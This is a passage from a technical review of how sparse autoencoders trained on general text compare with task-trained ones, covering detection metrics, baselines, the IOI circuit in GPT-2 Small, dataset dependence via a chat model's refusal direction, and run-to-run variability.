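Because most latents are zero on most inputs, most comparisons between examples are ties. If a latent is active on a share $r$ of the examples with the feature and never on the others, then $A = 0.5 + r/2$. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.65 for some of its counts. A latent can reach that threshold while missing 70% of the examples with the feature, but its F1 would be at most 0.46.

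AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare the feature is. Suppose a latent is active, always at the same strength, on 95% of the tokens with a feature and 5% of those without it. Its AUROC is 0.95, but if only one token in a thousand has the feature, about 98% of the latent's activations are on tokens without it. So a latent can have a high AUROC on a balanced set of task prompts and still respond mostly to something else on web text.

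### Similarity to a known direction

If the direction of a feature in activation space is already known, one can compare it with each latent's decoder direction:

$$\cos(d_j, v_c) = \frac{d_j \cdot v_c}{\lVert d_j\rVert\,\lVert v_c\rVert}$$

The direction $v_c$ usually comes from labelled data, as in the supervised dictionaries that Makelov and colleagues built for IOI. Once $v_c$ is known, the comparison is quick because it needs no further examples.

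Whether a cosine is high depends on the number of dimensions and latents. Benson and colleagues use 64-dimensional vectors, where the closest of 1,024 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.41. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the closest of 25,000 random directions would reach only about 0.15.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compared SAEs for image models with directions from classifiers trained on human-labelled concepts. One of their scores finds the most similar concept for each latent and averages the similarities over all latents. An SAE with a perfect match for every concept would still score badly if it also had thousands of latents for other things. To measure coverage, one has to find the most similar latent for each concept instead.

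A close direction also doesn't guarantee that the latent activates at the right times, because the encoder determines when it activates. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also correlate each latent's activations with those of each concept across the data.

### Splitting, absorption and groups of latents

All of these measures can fail when the SAE divides a feature among several latents. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

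Suppose those eleven latents each covered an equal share of the mentions of San Francisco, with no overlap, and were never active elsewhere. Each would have perfect precision but a recall of 9%, an F1 of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.55. Someone searching for a single matching latent would conclude that the largest SAE had lost the San Francisco feature, although the eleven latents together detect it perfectly. With an AUROC threshold of 0.65, this search would miss any feature split evenly in this way among more than three latents.

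In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some examples of its feature, and more specific latents represent the feature there instead. For example, a latent for women's names might not activate on "Mary" because a separate "Mary" latent also encodes that it is a woman's name. The general latent's recall is still 98% if the test uses 50 women's names equally often, but zero if every prompt is about Mary. Absorption also lowers cosine similarity. If the "Mary" latent's direction is an equal mix of two perpendicular features, its cosine similarity with each is only 0.71.

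Coverage can also be overestimated, because one latent can count as the match for several entries on the list. A latent for "yellow", for example, might match a bird's yellow head, yellow crown and yellow throat, even though the SAE doesn't distinguish these features.

Matching features to small groups of latents helps with splitting and absorption. Klotz and colleagues build each group one latent at a time:

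1. Choose the latent that best matches the labelled examples, with more weight on precision than on recall.
2. Set aside the examples on which it is active.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining examples.
4. Continue until another latent no longer raises the group's F1, or the group reaches a size limit, by default three.

The group counts as active if any of its latents is active. In the "Mary" example, suppose a second latent is active on 15 of the 20 prompts that the first one missed and on 5 new wrong ones. The pair then has a precision of 0.68, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.79, up from 0.73 for the first latent alone.

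Latents work better in combination when each is chosen for what the others miss. When Klotz and colleagues combined the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores, the average F1 above baseline for one type of SAE was 0.08 at a size of 256 latents and 0.16 at 2,048. Their stepwise method, which chooses latents this way, reached 0.34 and 0.40.

Groups of latents need a size limit because a large enough group can detect almost anything that the activations contain. The test then measures whether the SAE has preserved the information rather than whether it has isolated it. With a limit of 20, half of the bird attributes needed five latents or fewer. Klotz and colleagues suggest that the SAE probably hasn't properly learned an attribute that needs more than ten.

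These problems matter when comparing a generic SAE with a task SAE. A wide generic SAE may split the task's features into more latents than a narrow task SAE does, so counting only single latents could make the generic SAE look worse than it is.

### Untrained SAEs as a baseline

A search over thousands of latents will find some good matches by luck. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect with untrained SAEs, whose weights are still random. They found that F1 rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, whether they matched single latents or groups of latents. This held for both image models and both collections of photographs. A larger dictionary therefore appears to cover more features even if the SAE is untrained.

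Their remedy is to subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size:

$$\Delta F_1 = F_1^{\text{trained}} - F_1^{\text{untrained}}$$

After this correction, larger SAEs no longer always scored better. For SAEs trained on bird photographs with the image model CLIP, BatchTopK did best with 512 latents, Matryoshka with 256 and TopK with 2,048. All of them scored well below a supervised classifier trained on the same activations, so much of the labelled information was in the activations but not captured by latents that matched the labels.

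Comparison with a random SAE is even more important when the test compares directions. Rocchi and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's direction as a sum of a few decoder directions with positive weights, and measured how much of its squared length they could recover. In one comparison, using ImageNet photographs and the image model DINOv2, they recovered 1% with a trained SAE and 87% with a random one. Random directions are spread so widely that sums of them can approximate almost any direction. But a linear fit from the activations of all the latents explained only 27% of the variance in the concept scores for the random SAE, compared with 77% for the trained one.

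Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove matches that arise because two things happen to appear together in the data. For example, one latent matched to "sports ball" seems to have responded to tennis scenes in general. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to change a single attribute, such as a bird's breast pattern, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off with it. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test. For TopK SAEs on bird photographs, matching kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The test is easier to apply to IOI, because swapping two names in a sentence changes only their order.

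### Unique coverage on satellite data

Unique coverage is the number of classes that at least one latent detects above a threshold. Benson and colleagues define it with folded AUROC:

$$\mathrm{UCov}_\tau = \Big|\Big\{c : \max_j\, \max(A_{jc},\, 1 - A_{jc}) \ge \tau\Big\}\Big|$$

"Unique" means that each class counts once, however many latents detect it. One latent can still account for several classes.

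Benson and colleagues applied this measure to AlphaEarth, a model that turns a year of satellite images into 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land. The list had 159 classes from existing maps, such as types of land cover and soil. They compared 1,024-latent SAEs with the 64 raw numbers and with the 64 components that principal component analysis (PCA) derives from them.

| Representation | Classes detected at 0.60 | Classes detected at 0.65 |
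|---|---|---|
| PCA | 153 | 143 |
| Raw embedding | 151 | 147 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 |
| ReLU SAE | 111 | 87 |

The raw embedding and PCA covered more classes than any SAE, and the ReLU SAE covered fewer than an untrained dictionary. Each row is a single run, so the small gaps may be due to chance. These results are for satellite embeddings and don't show that raw activations would beat SAEs on a language model.

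Unique coverage does not measure how many groups each feature matches. Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 broad groups, and the median raw dimension matched 12 of them. One dimension might separate water from land and also forest from desert, and it counts towards every group it matches. Of the Matryoshka SAE's live latents, 88% matched at most one group, but 80% matched none. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did equally well on this measure, so the specificity seems to come from sparsity rather than from what the dictionary learned.

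The rule for counting covered classes can reverse the ranking of the raw embedding and the SAEs. If each dimension or latent could count only for its best class, the raw embedding could cover at most 64 of the 159 classes, and the SAEs would score well above it.

Splitting probably explains part of the SAEs' lower coverage. With 16 of 1,024 latents active on a typical square, the average latent is active on about 1.6% of the land, but a latent must be active on at least 30% of a class (or of everything outside it) to reach 0.65. Three of the Matryoshka latents respond mainly to woody vegetation, one mostly in tropical rainforest climates, one often in hot semi-arid regions and one mostly in cold northern climates. None of them would detect trees well worldwide, though a group of them might. Benson and colleagues scored only single latents, so we can't tell from their table how many of the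 missing classes a small group would recover.

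## On a circuit that is already understood, how do web-text and task-trained autoencoders compare?

Indirect object identification (IOI) suits a comparison of SAEs because Wang and colleagues had already identified the features that matter for it in GPT-2 Small: the two names (IO and S) and their order (Pos). Makelov and colleagues used this knowledge to compare task SAEs with generic SAEs trained on OpenWebText. They checked whether the model could still do the task from an SAE's reconstructions, and whether swapping a few latents could change one of these features without disturbing the others.

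The task SAEs did better on both tests. It is harder to say how much of their lead comes from the training text, because the generic SAEs were weak in other ways too, and only the task SAEs were later improved.

### A dictionary built from labelled prompts

An SAE's score on a task means little unless one knows what a good dictionary could achieve there. Makelov and colleagues therefore built a supervised dictionary directly from labelled prompts. Take the activation $a(p)$ at one place in the circuit, such as the output of one head, on prompt $p$. The vector for "the indirect object is $x$" is the mean activation over prompts with that indirect object, minus the mean over all prompts:

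$$u_{\mathrm{IO}=x} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(p) \mid \mathrm{IO}(p) = x\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a(p)\big]$$

The vectors for S and Pos have the same form. To reconstruct an activation, one adds the three vectors that apply to the prompt:

$$\hat a(p) = \mathbb{E}[a(p)] + u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{IO}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{S}=\mathrm{S}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{Pos}=\mathrm{Pos}(p)}$$

For the prompt about Mary and John, these are the vectors for "the indirect object is Mary", "the subject is John" and "the indirect object comes first".

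Plain averaging works here because the three attributes vary independently. Prompts with Mary as the indirect object have about the same mix of subjects and orders as the whole set, so the effects of those attributes cancel when the overall average is subtracted. When attributes are correlated, Makelov, Lange and Nanda recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares instead. They also show that if a linear classifier can't predict an attribute from the activation at all, the attribute's vectors shrink to zero as the amount of data grows. Adding an irrelevant attribute therefore does little harm.

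These dictionaries cover the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit. A head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. The match between query and key determines how much attention a position gets, and the output is the mix of the values weighted by that attention. Each dictionary uses 20,000 prompts, with another 5,000 for checking.

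The supervised dictionary serves as an upper reference because it is built with the right attributes, one vector for each value, and only three active vectors per activation. An SAE could in principle do better, because it can vary the strength of a latent, whereas each vector in the supervised dictionary always has the same strength. A supervised dictionary can also fail if it uses the wrong attributes. One that described each prompt by its first, second and third names approximated the model's behaviour poorly.

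### Sufficiency and necessity scores

The sufficiency score measures how well the model does the task when the reconstruction replaces the activation. If $LD$ is the logit difference, and $a \leftarrow \hat a$ means running the model with that replacement, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[LD(a \leftarrow \hat a)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[LD\big]}$$

The denominator was about 3.3 on their prompts, and a score of 1 is best.

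The necessity score measures what happens when everything the SAE captured is gone. The researchers replaced the activation with its mean over IOI prompts plus the SAE's error term, $\mathbb{E}[a] + (a - \hat a)$. If the SAE captured all the task's information, none remains in the error term, and the model should do as badly as it does with the mean alone. So

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\big|LD_{\text{mean + error}} - LD_{\text{mean}}\big|}{\big|LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{mean}}\big|}$$

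For example, if the logit difference is 3.3 normally, 0.3 with the mean and 0.9 with the mean plus the error term, necessity is $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$.

The sufficiency score has no such baseline, so it can be too high. If replacing some heads' outputs with their mean still left a logit difference of 1.1, an SAE that always output the mean would score 0.33 for sufficiency, even though its output carried no information about the names.

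Replacing the activations of one head often has little effect, so the researchers replaced whole groups of heads that do the same job. They call these groups cross-sections of the circuit and tested six:

| Cross-section | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Outputs of Duplicate Token and Induction heads | Which name occurs twice, and where |
| Values of S-Inhibition heads | The same signal, as these heads read it |
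| Outputs of S-Inhibition heads | The same signal, now at the last token |
| Queries of Name Movers and their backups | The signal about which name to avoid |
| Queries and keys of Name Movers and their backups | That signal, and the names and positions it acts on |
| Outputs of Name Movers and their backups | The name that the model will output |

### Task SAEs were sufficient, and generic SAEs weren't

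The supervised dictionary scored well on both sufficiency and necessity. Makelov and colleagues found that, among standard ReLU SAEs, task SAEs also did well on both, while generic SAEs did not. They describe this as the overall pattern and plot the score for each cross-section as a bar without printing its value. In the first version of the paper, a May 2024 preprint, they judged the task SAEs to be significantly worse than the supervised dictionary but still usable, and the generic SAEs to be notably worse than the task SAEs.

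They attribute the gap to the training text, since IOI prompts are a much better fit for the IOI task than web pages are. This is plausible, but the two kinds of SAE also differed in other ways:

| | Task SAEs | Generic SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 IOI prompts | 250 million activations from OpenWebText |
| Latents | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| L0 for most SAEs | Below 25, on IOI prompts | 2 to 12, on OpenWebText |
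| Recovery for most SAEs, against mean ablation | Over 80% of the logit difference, on IOI prompts | 40% to 90% of the loss, on OpenWebText |
| Tuning | Four penalties per location, many checkpoints | One initial penalty, changed where results were poor |

Some of the generic SAEs were poor even on web text, which they were trained on. The worst recovered only 40% of the loss there, though this was measured against mean ablation, a stricter baseline than zero ablation. Its failure on IOI is therefore weak evidence about good generic SAEs. Across the generic SAEs, between 20% and 90% of latents were dead. The researchers trained fewer generic SAEs because each one took more resources to train, and they say that more tuning might improve the results considerably.

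The task SAEs may also have benefited from being allowed more active latents (a higher L0). But allowing the generic SAEs more wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the sparser ones generally did better on the IOI tests, even when they recovered less of the loss on OpenWebText. Choosing a generic SAE by loss recovered could therefore have led to a worse choice for this task.

### Editing one attribute at a time

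An SAE can reconstruct an activation well without separating the attributes in it. To test for separation, the researchers tried to change a single attribute by swapping latents:

1. Take a source prompt and a target prompt that differ in one attribute, such as Mary or Mike as the indirect object.
2. Run the SAE on both activations and note which latents are active in each.
3. Remove some of the source's latents and add some of the target's, changing at most $k$ in total, so that the edited activation comes as close as possible to the target's.
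4. Run the model on the source prompt with the edited activation, and compare its next token with the one it predicts if the target's real activation is put there instead.

Written as a formula, step 3 is

$$\min_{\substack{R \subset S,\; A \subset T\\ |R \cup A| \le k}} \Big\lVert\, a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i d_i - a_t \,\Big\rVert_2$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the source and target activations, $S$ and $T$ are their active latents, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the latents' strengths. Trying every combination would take too long, so a greedy search picks the latents. The edit starts from the original activation rather than its reconstruction, so the SAE's error term stays in place. An SAE that leaves out a lot can therefore still pass, provided that it has the right latents for the attribute.

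Edit accuracy is the share of edits for which the two predictions in step 4 agree. Each edit with the supervised dictionary subtracts one vector and adds another ($a - u_{\mathrm{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\mathrm{IO}=\text{Mike}}$), and these edits agreed with the real activation more than 80% of the time. The comparable setting for an SAE is $k = 2$.

Accuracy alone would reward an SAE that simply overwrote the activation. With 216 names, an SAE could have a separate latent for each of the roughly 93,000 combinations of IO, S and Pos. Swapping one latent for another would then produce a perfect edit, but the SAE wouldn't have separated anything. The researchers therefore also measured the size of each edit. Each latent has a weight, which is its contribution to the reconstruction:

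$$w_i = \frac{(f_i d_i) \cdot (\hat a - b_{\mathrm{dec}})}{\lVert \hat a - b_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert_2^2}$$

The weights of all active latents add up to 1, and edit magnitude is the total weight of the latents that the edit removes. In the example with 93,000 latents, the magnitude would be 1. A good edit has high accuracy and a magnitude close to that of the supervised edit.

The test doesn't work well for the subject's name. Changing only that name rarely changes the model's prediction, so the prediction without any edit already matches the target most of the time. The useful results are for IO and Pos.

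### How the conclusion changed between 2024 and 2025

In the 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues concluded that neither kind of SAE controlled the model as well as the supervised dictionary. Swapping two to six latents in the task SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The generic SAEs often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect, and these edits sometimes removed nearly all the weight. Since most of the generic SAEs averaged 2 to 12 active latents on web text, changing that many may have replaced almost everything in the reconstruction.

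The preprint also reports a control in which task SAEs were trained on the IOI prompts with their decoder directions frozen at random starting values. These SAEs did much worse than ordinary task SAEs, which shows that the learned directions matter. They did about as well as the generic SAEs, so on this test, directions learned from 250 million web-text activations were no more useful than random directions with an encoder fitted to the task.

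Makelov then searched for better task SAEs. He trained for 2,000 passes over the data, restarted dead latents twice and lowered the learning rate towards the end. Saving 14 checkpoints for each of four penalties gave him 56 candidates per location, and he kept the one whose edits came closest to the target activation. He also tried two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs.

The published 2025 version reports more positive results. With $k = 2$, gated and especially TopK task SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary, while ReLU task SAEs remained markedly worse. The TopK SAEs used only three latents per activation, the same number as the supervised dictionary. They did well even without a search over checkpoints, so their success isn't just a result of picking the best of many candidates. Edits were more accurate when the greedy search could choose any active latents than when it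 had to use those with the highest F1 for the attribute.

ReLU task SAEs can also be good enough on a simpler task. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17" with a later year. When Makelov and colleagues edited the starting year by exchanging two latents in seven heads, the model's answer matched the target 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit.

The revised conclusion applies only to task SAEs. The generic SAEs in the published IOI comparison still use the ReLU design, and they did even worse at editing than the ReLU task SAEs. Changing the design made a large difference for task SAEs, so it might do the same for generic ones.

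### Newer SAEs trained on general text

The published paper has one small test of TopK SAEs trained on general text. It uses a four-layer model with 33 million parameters, and both the model and the SAEs were trained on the same collection of simple children's stories. The SAEs have 8,192 or 16,384 latents, of which 32 or 64 are active. Each test prompt introduces a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ends with "really loved both", so either the animal or the sport could come next.

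The researchers edited one of the two and counted how often the new animal had the highest logit among the six animals in the test. It did so 77.1% of the time when they inserted the real activation from the target prompt, and 73% of the time with the supervised vectors. Changing two to eight SAE latents didn't match the supervised vectors, even though the SAEs explained the variance well. This suggests that a TopK design alone doesn't solve the problem. But eight changes are a small edit when 32 or 64 latents are active, whereas a single swap in the IOI test replaced one of only three active latents.

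*SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) provides broader evidence from large public SAEs by extending the method to models and tasks whose circuits nobody had mapped by hand. Its procedure finds the cross-sections automatically. For each attribute, it takes pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute and estimates the effect of patching each connection between heads. The estimate is the change in the sending head's output multiplied by the gradient of the logit difference, averaged over the two prompts. This takes much less compute than patching every connection individually. The procedure then uses least squares to build supervised dictionaries at the most important places.

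Training a new SAE for each head would also take a lot of compute, so Venhoff and colleagues reuse SAEs trained on the residual stream, to which every head adds its output. They keep the active latents whose directions align with the head's output at least as well as average. They then fit new strengths for these latents by least squares to approximate the head's output.

On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and over 90% of its edits succeeded. Two public SAEs, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, fell short on all of these tests, although the larger one did better than the smaller. Even 16 changes to their latents mostly failed to edit the subject or the order of the names. The sufficiency score here includes the mean-ablation baseline that the original lacks:

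$$\frac{|LD_{\text{reconstruction}} - LD_{\text{mean}}|}{|LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{mean}}|}$$

As a result, the sufficiency scores in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

Venhoff and colleagues also tested an induction task, in which the model must continue a repeated pattern of names. The supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on both measures in GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Gemma-2-2B, and more than 80% of their edits succeeded. For Gemma-2-2B, they used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. With 16 changes, edits to one of the two names succeeded 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 0% without any edit. With the smallest edits, the wider SAE succeeded on 25% of prompts and the narrower one on about 5%.

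Gemma Scope's SAEs use the newer JumpReLU design and were trained on billions of tokens, so these results make it less likely that the generic SAEs in the original experiment failed only because they were old and poorly tuned. The wider SAEs also did better, which suggests that some of the gap comes from having too few latents. But the evidence is indirect, because the SAEs were never trained on the outputs of single heads, and some of the loss may come from using residual-stream latents instead. The tests also used only ten names and 250 examples. They included no task SAEs, so they show that generic SAEs fall short of a supervised dictionary but not that a task SAE would do better on Gemma.

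### Both kinds of SAE have interpretable latents

The generic SAEs look much better when judged only on whether they have latents related to the task. Makelov and colleagues compared each latent with a list of possible interpretations, such as "the indirect object is Mary", "the subject is John and comes first" or "the indirect object comes second", and picked the one with the highest F1. Many latents in both kinds of SAE had an F1 above 0.8, so their precision and recall were both at least 0.67. Only some of a generic SAE's latents were active on IOI prompts, but they still found interpretations for between 25 and 1,176 latents in each generic SAE they examined. These interpretations were similar in kind to those for task SAEs.

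The interpretations also matched what Wang and colleagues had found about the heads. SAEs for the Duplicate Token heads had latents for the repeated name, those for the Name Movers' queries had latents for position, and those for the Name Movers' outputs had latents for the name to be copied.

A latent with a high F1 can still match many names, because the interpretations included unions of up to 10 names for task SAEs and, in the preprint, up to 30 for generic ones. One latent for a Name Mover's output matched "Ashley" alone with an F1 of 0.95. Another, apparently from a generic SAE, matched 23 names with an F1 of 0.86, and about half of them began with "E". On web text, it was active before words starting with "E". Such a latent is related to the task and easy to describe, but it can't by itself determine whether the model outputs "Emily" or "Ethan". This may partly explain why generic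 SAEs can have many interpretable latents and still reconstruct the task badly.

Training on the task doesn't guarantee good coverage either. The queries of one Name Mover head contain both names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The researchers trained task SAEs on these queries with up to 100,000 prompts and 8,192 latents. The best SAE had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the indirect objects, but no SAE had such a latent for more than about 10% of the subjects. This gap appeared even though the supervised vectors for the indirect objects were only slightly longer than those for the subjects. The order of the names has two values, but the SAEs divided it among ten or more latents with no clear meaning. Simple simulations reproduced both effects.

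### General-text SAEs revealed how the circuit marks position

Generic SAEs have also improved the account of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had found that the circuit passes on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they hadn't worked out what the signal encoded. It could have been the name's place in the sentence, for example, or the distance between its two mentions.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked this out using SAEs trained on general text. They trained one SAE for each attention layer of GPT-2 Small, on the outputs of all 12 heads together. Layers 5 and 6 contain the circuit's Induction heads. In layer 5, they split the activation into SAE latents plus the error term, then zeroed one latent at a time and measured the change in the logit difference. Three latents stood out, all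 active on repeated words, and their activity depended on whether the first occurrence had come before or after the word "and".

This suggested that the position signal encodes only whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this without the SAEs. They patched the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from altered prompts into the original run at the second mention of the subject, then compared the resulting logit difference with the one they got by setting those outputs to zero.

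| Change to the prompt | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions, with the repeated name on the same side of "and" | 93% |
| "and" replaced by "alongside", with nothing else changed | 43% |

The first change does little damage even though it disrupts the names, their absolute positions and the distance between them, while the second does far more by changing one word. The generic SAEs had led the researchers to a feature that studies of whole attention heads had missed, and these results confirm it without relying on the SAEs.

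This success is compatible with the poor sufficiency scores of generic SAEs. The researchers kept the error term while they removed latents, so the model lost nothing that the SAE had failed to capture, and they needed only a few good latents in one layer rather than a complete reconstruction. When they replaced a layer's attention output with its reconstruction, the logit difference stayed about the same in layers 1 to 6 but fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in later layers, but the model's predictions as a whole changed a lot, so the reconstructions probably damaged the model there too. Because the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, these SAEs couldn't support an analysis of the whole circuit.

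The usual score, loss recovered on general text, didn't predict which layers' SAEs would work on IOI. The layer 0 SAE recovered 99%, the highest of the twelve, yet it damaged performance on the task. The layer 1 SAE recovered only 78% and left performance intact.

### An audit of the prompts that GPT-2 Small gets wrong

An interpretable latent can also suggest the wrong cause. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) examines the 61 of 300 IOI prompts that GPT-2 Small failed. The researchers used a public generic SAE with 24,576 latents at the input to layer 8 to look for latents that differed between failures and successes, and found 146 after a strict correction for the number of tests. The strongest had an average activation of 10.3 on failures and 0.2 on successes, and its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys.

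The explanation lay in the prompts. One of the eight objects that a person could hand over was "the keys", and the model failed 42 of the 45 prompts with this object (93.3%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). One might suppose that the model mistakes door keys for encryption keys, and that this disrupts the circuit. Three checks count against that story, or at least against this latent's part in it:

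- Removing the latent's contribution didn't help. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%.
- The raw activations predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929, and the 100 strongest latents reached 0.927, so the SAE added nothing to the prediction.
- In five random samples of prompts, the "keys" prompts failed between 75% and 93.3% of the time, but this latent came first in only one of them. (Only the prompts changed, not the SAE.)

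The prediction depends mostly on whether the prompt contains "keys", which has nothing to do with the two names or their order, so the near-equal AUROCs don't show that the generic SAE kept everything relevant to the task. Without the "keys" prompts, only five latents still differed significantly between failures and successes.

It isn't clear that the circuit fails on these prompts. The audit counted a failure whenever the model's first word wasn't the right name. GPT-2 Small almost always gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on IOI prompts, so many of the failures probably involve a word other than the two names. If so, the circuit may have ranked the right name above the wrong one, but an unrelated word scored higher. The logit difference between the names on the "keys" prompts would show whether the circuit ranked them correctly.

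## Is the difference due to the training text, the model or chance?

The task SAEs and generic SAEs in the indirect object identification (IOI) comparison differed in width, sparsity and tuning as well as in training text. To isolate the effect of the text, an experiment has to vary only that. It also needs a baseline for how much two SAEs differ when only their random starting weights change, because training twice on the same text can produce surprisingly different dictionaries.

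### Two texts and two models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) varied the text and the model separately in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained one SAE for each combination of two models and two texts. The models were the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small language model. The base version learned only to predict text, while the chat version also learned to answer users. The texts were the Pile and LmSys-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations between users and various chatbots.

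All four SAEs have the standard ReLU design and 32,768 latents. Each was trained on 400 million tokens with the same hyperparameters, and reads the residual stream near the middle of the model. The researchers wrapped each Pile passage in the markers that Qwen uses for a user's message, so the chat format wasn't new to the Pile SAEs.

For the two SAEs trained on the chat model, the results on each kind of text were:

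| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat logs | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| Chat logs | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |

Each SAE explains about 6 percentage points more variance than the other on the kind of text it was trained on. Sparsity can't account for this, because the SAE with the worse reconstruction used more latents in both tests. The Pile SAE also explained more variance on the Pile, so it wasn't simply a bad SAE, as some generic SAEs in the IOI comparison were.

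### The refusal direction

The gap was much larger for one direction that matters in chat. Chat models decline some harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether they do. Kissane and colleagues computed this refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, as the difference between the average activations on the last token:

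$$r = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{harmless}]$$

They then put the same activations through each SAE and subtracted the average reconstructions. The decoder bias cancels, which leaves

$$\hat r = \sum_j \Delta_j\, d_j, \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}[f_j \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[f_j \mid \text{harmless}]$$

so each latent contributes in proportion to how differently it responds to the two kinds of request. The chat-log SAE's version of the direction was much closer to the real one.

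To see how many latents each SAE needed to approximate $r$, the researchers ranked the latents by the size of $\Delta_j$, kept the top $k$ and fitted new coefficients. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat-log SAE.

The latents also differed in what they responded to. Of the three with the largest $\Delta_j$ in the chat-log SAE, two were active at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless requests. In the Pile SAE, the top latent was often active at the end of the chatbot's replies, and the next was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The chat-log SAE also did better in tests that edited the model with single latents.

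### Separating the text from the model

The researchers tested all four SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction, which should favour the SAEs trained on that model's activations. Even so, the base-model SAE trained on chat logs reconstructed the direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. It also had a latent closer to the direction than any in that Pile SAE.

Suppose the model and the text contribute separately to an SAE's score, so that the score is $M + T$. Then the result says that

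$$M_{\text{base}} + T_{\text{chat}} > M_{\text{chat}} + T_{\text{Pile}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T_{\text{chat}} - T_{\text{Pile}} > M_{\text{chat}} - M_{\text{base}}$$

Changing the training text from the Pile to chat logs helped more than changing the model from base to chat. The model may still matter, and for another pair of models it might matter more than the text. The same researchers had earlier found that an SAE trained on a base model usually works on the chat version too, but not for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights changed unusually much in chat training. For such a model, the choice between base and chat could matter more.

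Chat logs and the Pile also differ in subject, style and structure, so an effect of the training text could come from any of these. Kissane and colleagues narrowed this down a little by training an SAE on the users' instructions without the chatbots' replies. It was trained on 100 million tokens, a quarter as many as the Pile SAE, but reconstructed the refusal direction better. So the advantage doesn't depend on the replies or on more training.

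The main weakness is that each combination had only one SAE, and all the SAEs used the ReLU design and were trained on one small model. Three SAEs trained on chat text beat the same Pile SAE, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain the result. But the Pile SAE could have been unlucky, and to judge that we need to know how much SAEs vary from run to run.

### Changing only the random seed

A random seed is a number that sets the random weights that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Every SAE for a given model was trained on the same data in the same order.

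Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired latents across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

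Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. Each had about 33,000 latents and was trained on activations from an MLP block in Pythia 160M, using 8 billion tokens of the Pile. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared portion was 30%. Adding more seeds increased the number of matches slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

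Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict the latent's activity fairly well from that description. The paired latent in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Both SAEs had trained on the same text, so finding the citation latent in an SAE trained on legal text but not in a generic one would not by itself show that the legal text caused the difference.

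A latent could easily appear only in the task SAE by chance. Suppose it has a 50% chance of appearing in any run, whichever text the SAE trains on. With one SAE per text, it will appear only in the task SAE 25% of the time. With three SAEs per text, the chance that it appears in all the task SAEs and none of the generic ones is $0.5^6$, or 1.6%.

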